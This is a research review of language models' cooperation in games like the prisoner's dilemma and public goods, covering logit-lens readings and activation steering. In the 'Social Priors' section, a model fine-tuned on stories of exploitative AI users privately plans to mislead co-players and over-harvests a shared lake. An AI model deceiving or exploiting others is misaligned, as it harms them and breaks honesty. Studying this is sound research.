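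### Base models and their trained versions

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to compare Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its base model. Both models process a prompt in 32 layers, and normally only the last layer produces an answer. The logit lens converts the state after each earlier layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. The researchers looked at how each model divided its probability between "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the named prisoner's dilemma.

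In the base model, the share on "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the last layer. In the instruct version, it reached 0.95 at layer 30 and then fell to 0.39 in the last layer. The tendency towards "Cooperate" therefore came before instruction tuning, which seems to have restrained it. The researchers suggest that models learn it from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone.

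This counts against safety training as the only origin, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one small model, and the base figures come from an older set of prompts on which the instruct version peaked at about 0.80 instead of 0.95. The instruct model's most likely continuation was also "Please respond with your answer", so the 0.39 compares two words that it was not going to write.

A base model's "Cooperate" is also hard to interpret as a choice. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) points out that base models are not agents in the way that instruction-tuned models are. Base models learn from billions of snippets of text with hidden contexts, so a base model may only be predicting what the writer of such a snippet would write next.

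Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, made a much larger comparison, covering seven families of small open models. Each family had a base version, a version trained on example responses and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the base versions cooperated most, on average, in all six two-action games. The table shows two of these games, each at the settings where players give up the least and the most by cooperating.

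| Game | Price of cooperating | Base | Trained on examples | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Each dollar contributed returns 80 cents to the contributor | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Public goods | Each dollar contributed returns 40 cents | 57% | 34% | 31% |
| Donation to two others | Each dollar given brings them $2.40 in total | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Donation to two others | Each dollar given brings them $1.10 in total | 54% | 13% | 9% |

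In the game closest to simple giving, the base models donated 54% of the time at both prices, which looks more like random choice than generosity. But they cooperated about 87% of the time in a game where joining a project pays off if enough others join, so their choices weren't random in every game.

The lower cooperation rates after training don't show that training removes generosity either. The prompts told the models to maximise their long-run points, and trained models are better at following instructions. Trained models also reacted more to their partners' past behaviour. Extending the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after training on examples and 11 in the final versions. Since each model played against copies of itself, a few early defections could have spread.

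Results from single decisions hint that the last stage of training adds some generosity. With no history and no mention of later rounds, the final versions contributed to the public good 8.6 percentage points more often than the versions trained on examples. But they were slightly less willing to donate, so the effect isn't general.

Training may teach models textbook solutions to games rather than kindness. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their trained counterparts predicted what people did in games. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds. In one-round games, trained models predicted better about four times as often as base models, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues had expected training to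 favour conduct that people approve of, such as fairness, but the equilibrium in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect. However, the models were predicting other people's choices rather than making their own.

### Training on descriptions of AI users

Training can also change how much a model cooperates without rewarding generous answers. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads. All four described people using AI for the same kinds of task, but with a different motive in each: to help others, to exploit others, to get ahead legitimately, or just to finish the task.

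The models then played a fishing game. Five players share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons, so each can safely take 10 tons a month. Groups of the original model sustained the fish stock for the full 12 months in all five runs. Groups of models trained on stories of exploitative users lasted 1.1 months on average. One such model playing with four originals depleted the lake in all 15 runs. It took 23 tons on average in the first month and always made private plans to mislead the others.

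Training on stories about helpful users did not make the model more cooperative in this game. Only 6 of 15 groups of the trained models lasted 12 months, a worse result than the original model's. Some of the trained models still had trouble with the game's answer format, so general damage from the training may explain part of the decline.

A trust game gives a better idea of what the training changed. The model could send up to $10 to a partner. The model trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents when the partner's record showed ten exchanges with little returned. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back, even though the other player still received the rest. A model that had stopped valuing other people's money should have sent little both times. The training therefore seems to have changed what the model expected of people more than how much it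 valued their money.

Distrust doesn't explain the lying in the fishing game, though, where the model behaved like the users in its training documents. That looks more like a learned role. Training on texts about misbehaving AI, or about misfortunes that were nobody's fault, did not produce the same pattern. Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, but some of the trust-game results differed.

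### Short and long reasoning

Longer reasoning often makes models less cooperative. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in groups of four, where each 100 points contributed returned 50 to the contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered immediately and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again lowered its cooperation by 58%. Li and Shirado also compared models built for reasoning with similar models that weren't.

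| Models (without and with reasoning) | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 95% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% and 2% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 3% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off and on | 99% and 93% | 100% and 96% |

The quick answer may be a polite habit, and deliberation may reveal the model's self-interest. Alternatively, deliberation may prompt the model to reproduce game-theory arguments. Neither explanation fits Claude well, because its answers hardly changed with deliberation.

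Some details suggest that the models were reciting familiar answers. GPT-4o wrote its own list of reasoning steps, and one example ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions hadn't asked for self-interest. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the public good in 100 trials. Yet in all 100 trials of another game, it spent 6 points to punish a player who had taken from someone else. A purely self-interested player would have spent nothing. R1 may have been giving the best-known answer to each game, which is free-riding in the first and punishment in the second.

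In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, the copies could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the original experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. The models' explanations cited the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often where cooperation collapsed than where it grew. This is also consistent with recitation, although the evidence comes from the models' stated reasons.

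More reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

The quick answers may also rest on a mistake. Llama-3.3-70B explained one full contribution as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally, so in a group of seven each token returned only about 0.23 to the player who gave it. Contributing could raise the model's own payoff only through rewards or later rounds. If a model contributes because it has misjudged the payoffs, its first answer wasn't generous, and longer reasoning may simply correct the error.

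Multiplying contributions by five in a group of four would help to separate these explanations. Each 100 points contributed would then return 125 to the contributor, so a self-interested player should contribute everything. A model that reasons at length and still keeps its points because "free-riding is the dominant strategy" is reciting a familiar answer instead of working out the payoffs.

Reasoning is probably not the main influence on how much newer models cooperate, since in Affonso's data it explained less of the variation in cooperation rates than the identity of the model's developer did.

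### How activation steering works

Inside a model, each piece of the prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. It works like this:

1. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "generous" and "selfish", and records the activations at one layer.
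2. The researcher averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. If the averages are (2, 7, 1) for "generous" and (2, 3, 1) for "selfish", the difference is (0, 4, 0). This difference is the "direction".
3. The researcher gives the model a neutral prompt and adds some multiple of the direction. If the neutral activations are (3, 4, 2), adding half the direction makes them (3, 6, 2), and subtracting half makes them (3, 2, 2).
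4. The later layers carry on from the changed numbers, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes.

Real activations have thousands of numbers. In a related method called patching, the researcher copies selected activation values from one run of the model into another. In clamping, the researcher fixes the activation's component along a direction at a chosen level.

If a model gives more when a researcher adds a direction to its activations, and less when the researcher subtracts it, the direction can affect giving. This doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the model relies on it without the intervention.

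### One word's difference in the dictator game

Zhang and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B gave 22.1% as a "selfish" decision maker, also ran the same prompt with the word "generous" and with neither word. The model gave 49.1% with "generous" and 46.4% with neither. The selfish prompt therefore moved it 52% of the way from its default to giving nothing, while the generous prompt moved it 5% of the way to giving everything. This model followed the selfish role much further than the generous one, although the 22.1% on its own looks like resistance to selfishness.

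The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts and differed consistently across eight rewordings. About a third of these were more active either in tasks that need several steps of reasoning or in tasks such as judging the mood of a sentence. Copying the reasoning-related features from the selfish run into the generous one lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Copying the features related to tasks like judging mood lowered it by 1.0 point, and copying a random set lowered it by 0.6.

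They also built a steering direction from these features. Adding it to a neutral prompt moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The effect carried over to other games. In the trust game, for example, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the direction added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

Two of the transfer results suggest that the direction represents something closer to "split evenly" than to concern for the other player. Adding it raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A player who cared more about the proposer's money should accept lower offers, because a rejection costs the proposer too. The researchers also report similar steering effects in dictator games where each dollar given brought the recipient only 10 cents. In the simplest model of giving, giving at that rate makes sense only for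 a player who values a stranger's dollar more than ten times as much as its own.

The direction might just favour certain numbers. Many of the features promoted words such as "zero", "split" and "50", and the model had to answer with a number. To check this, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so a bias towards 50 would be unlikely to show. A better check would be to ask the model to divide $100 between two accounts of its own. If steering also moves that answer towards $50, the effect has little to do with generosity.

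### An altruism direction in six games

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoided part of this problem by building its direction without any games. Qwen2.5-7B answered 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as charity and helping colleagues, under instructions to be either altruistic or self-interested. The direction was the average difference between the two kinds of answer.

Altering the model's activations along a direction learned from charity dilemmas raised its average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. The direction was also tested in the trust and ultimatum games, the prisoner's dilemma, a fishing game, and a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss. A pull towards an even split can't fully explain a gift above $50, and a direction learned from charity dilemmas is unlikely to represent the word "cooperate". This is the best evidence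 so far that something broader than one game's vocabulary can control giving.

Subtracting a small amount of the direction made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it offer more in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. A simpler explanation is the wording of the training instructions. The self-interested ones described prudence more than greed, for example by suggesting help only when it "doesn't significantly cost you". The direction therefore ran from prudence to self-sacrifice, so subtracting it needn't make the model greedy. The starting gift was also only $15, so it couldn't decrease much.

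Steering sometimes changed the model's words more than its choices. In the compensation game, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings another model gave it, but raised the amount it offered by only 50%. Steering along a separate forgiveness direction made it sound more forgiving in the trust game but send less money.

### A dial for "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report the most striking example of control. They clamped one direction at layer 22 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to twenty levels from −30 to +30, and the share of probability on "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0 to 0.925. This share comes from the same two-word comparison as before, so it doesn't measure how often the model cooperates in play. At the top setting, the model's text began "Please make a decision, and we" rather than with a choice.

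The direction itself is also doubtful. Repeating the extraction on three new sets of prompts produced three nearly identical directions, but they were almost unrelated to the original. Clamping the new directions at +30 gave "Cooperate" shares between 0.08 and 0.51, compared with 0.39 without intervention. So the standard procedure produced a direction that could suppress "Cooperate" but hardly promote it.

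Two of the random directions had surprisingly large effects. Between the two extreme settings, one moved the share from 0.79 to 0.11 and the other from 0.86 to 0.04. The researchers describe the random directions as erratic and inconsistent in sign, but a random direction has no correct sign, so one that works in reverse can still control the share. The third random direction had little effect at +30 or −30 beyond lowering the share. The original direction had a wider range and a smooth response, but a large change in the share is evidently not enough on its own to identify a cooperation mechanism.

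Another problem is the direction's effect in the stag hunt, a game where two players earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Hunting hare always earns 3. A player who valued the other's payoff would lean towards the stag, yet adding the "cooperative" direction moved the model towards the hare. This is poor evidence that the direction represents cooperation, although the researchers count it as successful transfer because the direction affected a game with different wording.

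The internal readings don't predict behaviour across models either. After the last layer, the share on "Cooperate" was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.82 for Llama-3-70B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say this order matches how the models played after reasoning step by step, but in their behavioural results Llama-3-70B, which had the highest share, defected in nearly every round.

### Which tests would identify the direction

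A direction that controls giving could represent a word, a habit of splitting evenly, a generous role or the weight the model gives to the other player's money. The first two should be fairly easy to rule out, because they predict different results when researchers add the direction in other games.

| What the direction represents | Payoffs swapped behind "cooperate" and "defect" | Each dollar given brings 10 cents | Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game |
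|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cooperate" | Model follows the word | No change | No change |
| An even split | No clear prediction | Gives more | Rises towards half |
| A weight on the other player's money | Model follows the payoffs | No change, unless the weight is huge | Falls |

Zhang and colleagues' direction behaved like an even split in both of the tests they ran. The internal surge that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found disappeared when they relabelled the options, which is consistent with the model responding to the word used in the original label.

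Intermediate prices would make the test more precise. Suppose steering doubles the weight the model puts on a stranger's dollar from 0.5 to 1. Before steering, giving a dollar is worthwhile only if the stranger receives more than $2. After steering, it is worthwhile if the stranger receives more than $1. Steering should therefore change the model's choices only when the stranger receives between $1 and $2 per dollar given. A direction that just represents "give more" would raise gifts at every price.

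A generous role is harder to rule out, because a model playing a generous character could respond to prices in the same way. This objection applies to every direction built from role prompts. In Kumar and colleagues' models, steering along a direction built from roles and character traits changed the amounts sent by at most 9 cents, far less than the differences between the trained models, which is some evidence against a general role. But this was a combined direction, and a more specific role could have had a larger effect.

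Researchers can separate a role from a preference by removing the generosity direction from the model's activations instead of adding it. They give the model no character to play, present many situations with different recipients and prices of giving, and set the activation along that direction to its average value in unrelated text. If the model gives less in all of these situations while still understanding the payoffs, its ordinary generosity depends on that direction. If it gives less only when a prompt asks for a generous character, the direction belongs to the role. Subtracting a "generous minus selfish" direction can't distinguish these cases, because it may have the same effect as telling the model to be selfish.

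There may be no single direction in a model's activations that controls generosity. Affonso found that models that cooperated a lot in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less for themselves in bargaining. If generosity is that specific to the situation, a direction that controls gifts in a dictator game may not affect how hard the same model bargains.
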